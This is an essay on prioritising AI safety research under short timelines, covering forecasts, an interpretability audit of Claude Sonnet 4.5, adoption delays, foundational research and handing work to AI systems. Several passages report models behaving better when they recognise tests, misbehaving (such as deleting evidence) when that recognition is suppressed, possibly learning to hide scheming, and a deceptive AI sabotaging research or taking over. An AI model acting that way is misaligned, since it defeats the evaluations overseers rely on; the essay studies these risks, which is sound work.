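The 2025 scores come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which based its RE-Bench figure on five of the test's seven tasks. Jurkovic's forecasts were too early for SWE-bench and probably for RE-Bench, but only by months.

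His prediction for the end of 2026 is harder to judge. METR published new measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with company data at the same 80% success rate. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. Jurkovic was roughly right about well-defined coding tasks, but too optimistic if he meant most of what programmers do.

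He was wrong about nationalisation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, which would be odd for a company about to be nationalised. Outside researchers have therefore kept more access than he expected.

In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029. He said his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too optimistic about benchmarks, and that benchmark scores had led to less real-world change than he expected. The new forecast put AGI almost four years away, further off than when he wrote the advice. Someone who had followed that advice by choosing a one-year project would have finished by then and could have chosen again.

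### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some near-term research is useful almost immediately. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used interpretability to check whether its safety tests were misleading. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its misconduct. The model misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But the new model remarked in more than 80% of the scenarios that it might be in a test, so the improvement might have been smaller in ordinary use.

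The researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that seemed to represent this recognition. They found some by giving the model pairs of sentences, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario, and subtracting the activity for the second from the activity for the first. They took others from patterns that an interpretability method had already extracted. Then they reran the scenarios while pushing the network's activity away from one pattern at a time, a technique called steering.

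Suppressing any of the 14 patterns tested made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some also made it misbehave. The highest misbehaviour rate was 8–9%, and most patterns gave either 1–5% or zero. Suppressing ten patterns chosen at random produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the network probably doesn't explain the result.

The 8–9% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably too high, but steering may have removed only part of the recognition, which would make it too low. Anthropic also could not rule out that the patterns included something of the model's ethical behaviour.

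Other tests suggest that the model had improved for reasons besides recognising when it was being tested. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests.

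This audit had all four features. It used the model that Anthropic was about to release, the researchers could check their method with random patterns, and Anthropic could run it without retraining the model. It also showed that a score of zero made the model look better than it was, which was useful even though nobody understood the mechanism. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which had tested the same model from outside, could say only that it couldn't rule out this explanation for the low rates of deception it found.

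Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of testing before release. But the audit only detected the problem and did not fix it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested.

### From paper to production

Nobody seems to have studied systematically how long safety research takes to reach the systems people use, but several cases have known dates.

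The method adopted most quickly came from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 within weeks of publication. The method compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to each possible next word and exaggerates the difference, so that rare changes in behaviour become common enough to find. In one experiment, it raised the rate of harmful answers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. When Anthropic used it to compare Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models, the exaggerated version mentioned tests more often and sooner.

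Putting a safeguard into a product takes longer. Early in 2025 Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block help with making weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced their use with Claude Opus 4 that May, less than five months later. Anthropic had prepared before it knew whether the model was dangerous enough to need the classifiers, because its policy would require stronger protection at some point.

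The first classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), both problems limited where developers could use them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1% to compute and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Much of the saving in compute came from probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. A probe checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

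Probes themselves took much longer to reach deployment. Researchers introduced the simplest kind in 2016, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reported the use of probes in Google's Gemini models almost ten years later. Some of that time passed before any chatbot was capable enough to need them.

These cases probably make adoption look faster than it is, because they leave out research that no developer ever used. In most of them, the company was also adopting its own work. An outsider who has to persuade a developer should allow more than the five months in the monitoring tool's schedule, unless the developer is already looking for what she offers.

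A researcher's work may also fail to reach the developers who most need it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that cautious companies adopt more outside safety measures than reckless ones do. Both might still adopt a measure that costs very little.

### Work that developers would do anyway

If developers will soon produce a result themselves, an outsider who produces it adds little. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers and found that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing before release. Short timelines favour these same areas. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classed 39% of the companies' relevant papers as work on improving human feedback in training.

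Probes are a good example. Hobbhahn complained in January 2025 that nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors such as probes work in practice. About a year later, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were using probes in production, though to catch misuse by customers rather than scheming by the model. Individual projects can overlap too. When Anthropic published its audit, Hua wrote in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that he had been working on a similar project at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

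Getting a result sooner still has some value, and it has more when timelines are short. Suppose a researcher gives a developer a tool six months before its own staff would have built it. If the median estimate for transformative AI is two years away, the chance that it arrives during those six months is about 16%, so her contribution is worth about 16% of the tool's full value. If the median is ten years, her contribution is worth about 3%.

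Independent testing is harder for a developer to replace, because someone outside the company has to do it. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and often get little time with a model. One tester told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' good side. A researcher who depends on a company for access may find it harder to publish bad news about its models.

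### Stronger systems and easy measurements

Methods that work now may fail on the systems that matter most. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, mhdempsey describes one researcher's argument that current models are the easy case because people can still check their answers and read their reasoning. The difficult problems, such as supervising a system more intelligent than its supervisors, have mostly not arisen yet.

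Even a small change can break a method. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, although the model was the same. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they redesigned the probes. The new design fixed the length problem but did little against attackers who adapted to the defence. Switching to a much more capable model is likely to cause more trouble than switching to longer texts.

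Hobbhahn's plan partly avoids this objection because it aims only to make the first automated researchers safe enough to use. Near-term methods then have to keep working for one or two more generations of models. If they fail sooner, or if the automated researchers can't solve the harder problems, the plan includes few alternatives.

Researchers who prefer testable work may also choose problems because they are easy to measure, which is a risk. If Anthropic had aimed only to reduce misbehaviour in its 100 scenarios, a score of zero would have looked like complete success. Hobbhahn noted that punishing a model whenever it visibly schemes might only teach it to hide the scheming, and the test score would improve either way. He thought the main obstacle to better alignment training was building tests reliable enough to guide it.

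Building those tests is getting harder. METR's November measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included both tasks that call for judgement and tasks with answers a computer can check. In one task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. People therefore still have to design good evaluations, and a researcher who can do this well has a better near-term project than one who adds another easily scored benchmark.

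## What is the case for foundational research when time may be short?

If the median date for transformative AI is two years away, a ten-year project such as the theory of agency has about a 3% chance of finishing in time. Nobody can test it on current systems, and half of it may be no use to a developer. Some researchers defend such work anyway because they doubt that anything quicker will help, think that money can't speed the work up later, or believe that nobody can foresee what the best science will be good for.

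### If nothing quick can work

An online post, *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, gives the simplest argument. Suppose a researcher is convinced that AI will probably soon cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and that no near-term approach can make this less likely. She should then work on big, slow projects, because a tiny chance of helping is better than none, even though the catastrophe will probably come before she finishes.

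The argument is valid, and it doesn't need the first premise. If quick projects are worthless, a slow one with any value is the better choice whatever the timeline. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which the post's author rejects. A reader replied that people have hardly tried any near-term approaches, so nobody can be confident that they all fail. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also thinks it unreasonable to call technical progress on alignment hopeless, because people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow.

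Suppose a researcher can choose between a theory that takes ten years and has a 10% chance of working if she finishes it in time, and a project that takes one year. The fourth column below shows how likely the one-year project must be to work for it to be the better choice, if success with either would reduce the risk equally. The last column shows the same threshold if success with the one-year project would reduce the risk only a tenth as much.

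| Median (years) | Theory is in time | Theory is in time and works | Chance the one-year project needs | Chance it needs if worth a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 29% |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0% | 5.4% | 54% |
| 30 | 79% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 81% |

With a median of two years, and if both projects would do equal good, a researcher should choose the theory only if she is more than 99.5% sure that the one-year project will fail. Even if the one-year project would do only a tenth as much good, a 5% chance of success would justify it. With a median of thirty years, the same project would need to be very likely to work. The argument for theory therefore appeals most to people who expect disaster soon, but they need to be the most certain that the shorter project will fail.

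Cutting a 90% risk of catastrophe to 89% prevents the catastrophe in one case out of a hundred, exactly as cutting a 10% risk to 9% would, though the first may feel hardly worth the trouble to a pessimist. The pessimist's 10% for the theory may also be too high, because if alignment is too hard for any method that could be ready within a few years, it may well be too hard for a theory that takes ten.

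The second premise has to cover politics as well as technical work. In December 2025, a commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that if there is too little time for the real work, researchers should try to gain more through activism and policy. If they moved the median timeline from two years to four, the chance that the theory is ready in time would rise from 3% to 18%. So even someone who is sure only theory can solve the problem might do more good by helping to slow AI down.

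### Work that nobody can hurry

Another argument for starting now applies to research in which each step has to wait for the one before. If adding people doesn't make the steps shorter, funders can't make up for lost years by hiring later.

Suppose making AI safe takes 200 person-years of testing, which researchers can divide among themselves, and a theory that develops in three successive steps of four years each. A hundred researchers could finish the testing in two years, and a thousand could finish it in about ten weeks, but neither group could finish the theory in less than twelve years. If funders wait until AI is six years away and then hire everyone they can find, the theory will arrive six years after the AI does.

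The United States had a similar experience in the Second World War. Mills and Mills (2020) quote Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, as saying that its advances were possible only because of a large backlog of earlier basic research. Those advances included radar and the atomic bomb. Bush was also arguing for public spending on basic science, but the timing of the bomb supports his claim. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and they could not have started on a bomb before physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938.

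In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that no kind of research can be divided without limit. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it and test it, probably several times. Large groups also have to avoid duplicating work. Trammell thinks these limits will apply to AI researchers too, though AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. He adds that hardly anyone has studied how strong the limits are, so nobody can say how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence.

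The search for the right concepts is probably the hardest part of theory to hurry, since researchers often can't state the next question until they have answered the last one. Einstein had a central idea of general relativity in 1907 and its final equations in late 1915. In between, he had to discover that he needed the geometry of curved spaces, and then learn it. A large team in 1907 would not have known what to work on. By 1915 the problem was clear enough for the mathematician David Hilbert to reach essentially the same equations at about the same time as Einstein. Much of agent foundations still looks like general relativity in 1907. Wentworth, for example, described the search for the next step in his theory as wide open.

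Theorem proving is easier to speed up once someone has stated the problem exactly. The Navier–Stokes problem had been stated exactly, and an AI system solved it.

Extra people can also help when nobody knows which approach is right, because they can try more approaches at once, though they don't make any one approach faster. Suppose each approach takes ten years and has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. If twenty researchers each try a different approach, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, but they still have to wait ten years to find out.

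Other theoretical work also has to be done in sequence, but starting it early gains little because it has to wait for evidence about AI systems that nobody has built. Ord's advice to put off research on details that nobody can yet foresee applies here.

For work that can't be hurried, how much a delay matters depends on the timeline. If a theory takes twelve years, starting a year later lowers its chance of being in time by about 3 percentage points when the median estimate for AI's arrival is ten years away, just under 2 points when it is thirty, and half a point when it is two. The argument for starting now is therefore strongest for people with middling timelines. Someone who expects AI in two years can reply that the theory will almost certainly be late whenever work on it starts, unless AI systems can take over the unfinished work, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*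 proposes.

### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote that it wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. Ngo replied in the comments on its post that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had devised the theories, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

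Newton is a better example for the second half of this argument than for the first. He could have named a use for his theory, because people already knew that sailors could find their longitude if astronomers could predict the Moon's position accurately, and he worked on that problem himself. But Britain's first nautical almanac for this method covered the year 1767, eighty years after he published his theory of gravity, so he would have failed the ten-year test. The famous successes are also a biased sample of curiosity-driven work, which in Newton's case included many years of alchemy.

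The computer scientist David Bau offers a different example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), his response to the same post. In 1609 Galileo improved the telescope, and the Venetian senators doubled his salary because the instrument could show them distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to learn something about the great debates of his day. Bau agreed and revised his account to include the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun. With that correction, the story supports work on deep questions that new tools have just made answerable. Bau thinks the nature of thought is now such a question and wants people to study it even without a practical reason. That may not persuade a researcher whose only aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

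Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had helped create dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo answered that the early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it turned to deep learning and pursuing better scores. He admitted this answer was not fully satisfactory.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to Ngo's claim, in the same comment, that much of the field had a "marginalist" mindset and was not even trying to solve alignment. Shah replied that many people believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from such work, so anyone who expects it to succeed should lean towards it. As an example, he said that monitoring AI systems' written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would be enough.

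Ngo then withdrew the word "marginalist" because he had used it both for work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders and for an engineering approach to making models more aligned. He wanted more of a scientific approach, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance.

By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed on more than their first comments suggested. Both accepted that "engineering", as they used the word, includes much of what most people would call science. Ngo said he did not believe that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, and he put the chance of doom below 50%. He also accepted that engineering might reduce the risk. Shah thought any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but agreed that scientific work was less likely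 to do so.

Shah and Ngo still disagreed about whether engineering does good on average. Shah was confident that it reduces the risk substantially, while Ngo thought its effects could easily be harmful or cancel out, and that relying on it meant relying on luck. Shah found this hard to reconcile with Ngo's moderate estimate of the probability of doom. If success is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, he argued, there should be many ways to make it more likely, and engineering should find some of them. The S-shaped curve that Cook and Corlouer used for funders rests on the same reasoning. Shah's reply is a good one unless people can't tell which changes are improvements.

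Shah's point about where most progress comes from is weaker as advice to one researcher, because the best choice for an individual also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Suppose engineering produces 90% of progress and 98% of researchers do it. The other 2% produce 10% of progress, so on average each of them achieves more than five times as much as an engineer. Google DeepMind's team expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented in interpretability because researchers enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether too many people are trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

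Timelines matter less to this dispute than the ten-year limit suggests. The team would still want frequent tests of its progress if AGI were twenty years away, and Ngo's doubts about engineering don't depend on when AGI arrives. A researcher whose median estimate for AGI is two years away could agree with Ngo about how breakthroughs happen and still expect the next one to come too late.

### How long theory has taken to pay off

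Studies of other fields suggest that it is hard to put foundational research to use within ten years. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a Pentagon study, traced twenty weapon systems and other major equipment back to 710 new ideas. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a system under development. Some research done purely to extend knowledge took twenty years or more. If the median AI timeline is five years, a nine-year project has a 29% chance of being ready in time and a twenty-year project has a 6% chance.

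The twenty-year figure rests on only about two ideas, the 0.3% that came from research with no practical aim. The investigators also looked only at work done after the Second World War, so they would have missed research that took longer to be used. A rival study for the National Science Foundation looked further back, at civilian inventions, and classed about 70% of the events behind them as research done without any application in mind. Most of that research was at least twenty years older than the invention.

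Patents show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that papers on responsible AI took more than eight years on average to reach a patent, but far less time to reach a code repository. Repositories are probably the better guide for alignment because developers can use published code at once, though a theory without code can't be used that quickly.

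Basic research isn't always slower than applied research, though. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that clinical papers took 10.5 years to be first cited in a patent, while basic science papers took less time. Even neglected work can prove useful. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 physics papers that other scientists had long ignored. Patents cited 16% of them, compared with about 4% of papers in general. The delay averaged 13.7 years but ranged from 1 to 29, so the average would have been a poor forecast for any one paper.

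Experts can also underestimate how soon a technology will arrive. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, a team in Chicago had a working nuclear reactor.

One line of alignment theory quickly led to a product, but not in the way the researchers had planned. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field written in 2026, describes several proposals from around 2018 for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. The same researchers later trained language models with human feedback, which contributed to ChatGPT in 2022. According to the history, this engineering had little to do with the theory, and its main effect was to speed up AI. The history favours agent foundations as a way to align the neural networks that companies are already building. Theorists would then at least not have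 to persuade developers to replace their technology.

The prediction that AI systems might behave differently when they recognised a test took longer to become useful. Researchers had warned of this for many years, but Google DeepMind's team says that nobody saw more than minor signs of it before 2025. That September, Anthropic checked for it in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic might have noticed the problem without the theory, since the model's output often included statements that it seemed to be in a test. But the delay came from waiting for a capable enough model rather than for more theory. If AI progress is faster than expected, this kind of theory becomes useful sooner, so a short timeline reduces its value less than it would if the theory always took a fixed time to become useful.

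## Which work should be left for AI systems to do later?

If AI systems become good at research before transformative AI arrives, a researcher whose project will take too long could start it and hand the unfinished work over to them. She could also leave them the whole project and do something else in the meantime.

### What an early start saves

Suppose a project needs six years of human work, and AI will make research ten times faster starting two years from now. If a researcher starts the project now, she will have four years of work left when the speed-up begins. With AI, that work takes 0.4 years, so she finishes 2.4 years from now. If she waits for the speed-up before starting, all six years of work take 0.6 years, and she finishes 2.6 years from now. Her two years of work before the speed-up therefore bring the result forward by about ten weeks.

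The saving doesn't depend on the length of the project. It equals the time she works before the speed-up, divided by the size of the speed-up, so she would also save ten weeks on a twenty-year project.

The ten weeks matter only if transformative AI arrives during them. With a median of five years and the same chance of arrival every year, the chance of that is about 2%. This is probably too low, because transformative AI is likely to follow soon after AI that makes research ten times faster. If it arrived at a random time in the twelve months after that AI, the chance of it falling in those ten weeks would be one in five. Even then, she would have given up two years in which she could have built two monitoring tools.

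A tenfold speed-up is plausible for research that consists mainly of thinking. Cotra estimated that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times faster, but Anthropic's overall progress only doubled, because experiments need computing power as well as people. A project that depends on large experiments might go only twice as fast, and starting it now would save a year. On this reasoning, mathematical theory is the easiest work to postpone.

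AI may also speed up only part of a project. For example, it can't shorten a two-year study of human behaviour to ten weeks. The table shows what happens to the six-year project if the researcher does the slow part first.

| Years of work that AI can't speed up | Finish if started now | Finish if left until the speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 years | 2.6 years | 0.2 years |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 1.1 years |
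| 2 | 2.4 years | 4.4 years | 2.0 years |

The order of the work matters a great deal. If two of the six years are slow work and she spends the first two years on the rest, she finishes after 4.2 years, only ten weeks sooner than if she had waited.

She also can't be sure that the speed-up will come. Suppose none of the work is slow, and she gives the speed-up a 75% chance of arriving on time. An early start saves ten weeks if the speed-up arrives and two years if it doesn't, because she would then have to do everything by hand. The average saving is about eight months.

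### Unfinished research as instructions

The calculation assumes that the AI systems would do the same research whether or not anyone had started it. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that they might not. People can direct AI systems' alignment research well only towards ideas they already understand fairly well. A half-finished theory can serve as a prompt. Without one, researchers will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

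Nesov's argument holds even for a researcher who is certain that takeoff is two years away, because they could spend those years making a theory clearer. Nesov thought the argument applied most to agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Interpretability and methods for controlling AI systems are more likely to be useful soon anyway.

An early start would save much more time if there were five ways to state the problem, only one of them led to a solution, and two years of human work would reveal which. An AI that tried them one at a time, at 0.6 years each, would need three attempts on average and finish after 3.8 years. With the human work, it would finish after 2.4 years. The early start would then save about seventeen months instead of ten weeks.

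Most of that advantage disappears if there is enough computing power to try all five at once, because the right one would still be ready after 2.6 years. But somebody would have to recognise the right one among the five finished theories. Human groundwork is therefore most valuable when results are hard to check, as they are in agent foundations.

One commenter concluded from this that if AI assistance is coming soon, researchers should first build a way to verify an approach and find out whether it can work at all. This means starting with the hardest part. A theorist who would normally prove the easy cases first might do better to look for the example most likely to disprove the theory, and leave the easy cases to AI.

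### Objections to relying on a hand-off

Charbel-Raphaël, an AI safety researcher, replied that short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful. He wrote that giving a future AI half a paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing, but that researchers could spend the same hours on monitoring current systems or on policy.

Charbel-Raphaël's rough tenfold discount is less damaging to theory than it sounds. Project B, the eight-year project in the earlier comparison, would be worth 4 if it finished in time. With a median of one year and no hand-off, the chance of finishing late cuts its value by a factor of 256, to 0.02. A tenfold discount would leave 0.4, not far below the 0.5 for project A, which takes a year. Someone who accepts his figure should still slightly prefer A, but should value B much more highly than the simple model implies.

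He also suspected motivated reasoning, since theorists have an interest in an argument that lets them continue their work. The argument could still be right, but that interest is a reason to ask any theorist who relies on it exactly what she plans to hand over to AI systems.

A more serious problem is that the researcher's ideas may be mistaken. Charbel-Raphaël warned that passing them on could entrench them, and suggested giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods and verification. A very capable AI might correct the theory's basic assumptions, but such an AI would probably need less guidance anyway. The researcher can reduce the risk by recording what she tried, why it failed and what result would make her give up the approach. This record would be useful even to an AI that rejected her theory.

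Other commenters doubted that people could trust the AI. One said that Nesov was assuming powerful AI would have few goals of its own, and another called the argument a way for researchers to feel better about what they were already doing. Cotra also takes distrust seriously, but thinks it applies to every kind of help, because an AI that wanted to take over would have as much reason to sabotage work on defences against biological weapons as work on alignment.

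The danger of handing work to AI systems depends on how well people can check the results. A computer can check a formal proof whatever the motives of the AI that wrote it. Nobody has a similar check for whether a definition of "goal" captures what people are worried about, and a deceptive AI could steer a theory towards an elegant but useless definition. One commenter on Nesov's essay would have humans keep the work that is hard to judge and the work that must be hidden from AI systems. Tests meant to catch a deceptive AI fall into both groups.

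### Who would supply the computing power

Even a good research agenda needs someone to run AI systems on it. Researchers outside the leading AI companies can do this themselves as long as at least one of those companies sells access to its best models.

One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* thought that such access would fail just when it mattered. Public models might be only ninety days behind the best private ones, but if AI were progressing ten times as fast as usual, that gap would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress. Companies might also restrict their best models to large, vetted customers because of the danger of cyberattacks. The commenter hoped that a company friendly to alignment researchers would arrange early access for them.

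Cotra discussed the same question with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. She expected the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI began to automate AI research, and to keep selling access. She was very unsure what would happen after that, because a small lead becomes a large one when growth keeps speeding up. A company might also value its computing power for its own research at more than any customer could pay. Cotra suggested that funders protect themselves by owning chips, or shares in companies whose value would rise with the price of computing.

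The price of using AI for research is already a concern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. An independent theorist could afford some AI use, but would need a large grant to match OpenAI's heaviest users.

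### Crunch time

A hand-off needs a period when AI systems are good at research and people can still control them. Cotra calls this crunch time. It would begin when AI had fully or almost fully automated AI R&D, and she thought that by default an uncontrollable superintelligence might follow only about twelve months later. People would use that time to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting against the next generation of AI systems. According to Cotra, the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this idea.

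The plan works only if the period lasts long enough for people to notice it and act, which she put at six months to a year. In the calculation at the start of this section, a six-month period would end after 2.5 years. The project begun now would finish about five weeks before then, and the postponed project about five weeks after. If the period lasted a year, both would finish in time.

The plan also depends on which abilities AI acquires first. AI might become very good at making other AI learn more efficiently while remaining poor at everything else. People would then see superintelligence coming but have no useful help from AI. Cotra thought much safety research was close enough to ordinary machine-learning research to avoid this problem, but she was less hopeful about moral philosophy, negotiation and policy.

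Several things would have to be ready beforehand, including a way to tell that the period has begun. For this, Cotra preferred direct measures, such as the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, over benchmarks. Another is a method for using the work of AI systems that nobody fully trusts. Without one, people would either check everything and slow the research down, or stop checking and give the AI an opportunity to take over.

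Companies would also need to decide in advance how much AI labour to move to safety work. Cotra thought the most likely failure was that they would move very little. For example, a company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. Wiblin noted that no company had committed to a figure. Cotra wanted the share to rise steadily in advance because large organisations find sudden changes difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how companies allocate computing power, which could help outsiders see whether the share going to safety is rising.

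Funders have a similar problem. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked at the time, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, and up to four layers of managers then considered it. She thought this process was unsuitable for spending a billion dollars quickly on AI labour.

Finally, she recommended starting early on anything that takes a long time no matter who does it, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. Alignment researchers can prepare on a smaller scale by describing their projects in enough detail to give to an AI system on the first day of crunch time. If they wait until then to start, deciding what to ask will use up part of the few months they have.

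A researcher may have less notice than Cotra expected. In 2025 Cotra predicted that AI would outperform top experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. In November 2026 she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Full automation is a much higher bar, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. It also notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

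### What AI can already do in research

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. A theorist who has reduced part of her work to a precise conjecture therefore has no reason to wait until crunch time to give it to an AI system.

Much of the evidence about other research comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, on the alignment problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of AI agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

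This result is impressive, and the experiment is cheap enough for a small charity to repeat. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The agents also spent far more hours on the problem than the humans did, so the experiment doesn't show that they did better research per hour.

By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI directs a smaller share of the research. The company's own figure, reported in September, was 26% (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

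OpenAI's figures show a similar division of labour. In August its AI agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked, and OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. When they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases.

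Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Anthropic's supervision experiment doesn't contradict this, because its agents always had a score to improve.

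Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the human 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human did badly, these figures don't mean that AI has better judgement than researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though another Claude model judged the suggestions and may have favoured answers like its own.

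If that improvement continues, AI may soon be good at choosing research directions, but it would be risky to count on it having this skill by the start of crunch time. Developers can train AI much more easily on tasks with quick, clear feedback than on tasks where success takes a year to recognise, so good judgement about theory may come late.

### Which human work gains value

Stating problems well becomes more valuable when AI can solve any well-stated problem. For the theory of agency, a researcher might collect cases that any good definition of a goal has to classify correctly, including cases that earlier definitions got wrong. AI systems could then propose hundreds of definitions and test them against these cases. Some definitions would no doubt pass every test and still be wrong, so the researcher would need to keep adding cases.

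Checking gains value for a similar reason. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases in which AI agents updated scientific programs. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. A study might need ten days of work and two days of checking. If AI cuts the ten days to one, the study takes three days instead of twelve, and two of the three are checking. A method that halves the checking time then saves a third of the total instead of a twelfth.

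Slow data collection is worth starting early because AI systems can't go back and collect data from years that have already passed. A commenter on Nesov's essay made this point about research on ageing, much of which consists of following slow changes in the body. Alignment has fewer obvious examples, but one would be a study of how the same group of people supervise AI systems over several years, and whether they become less careful. Researchers would have to keep records throughout the study, but they could leave the analysis to a later AI system, which could do it in an afternoon.

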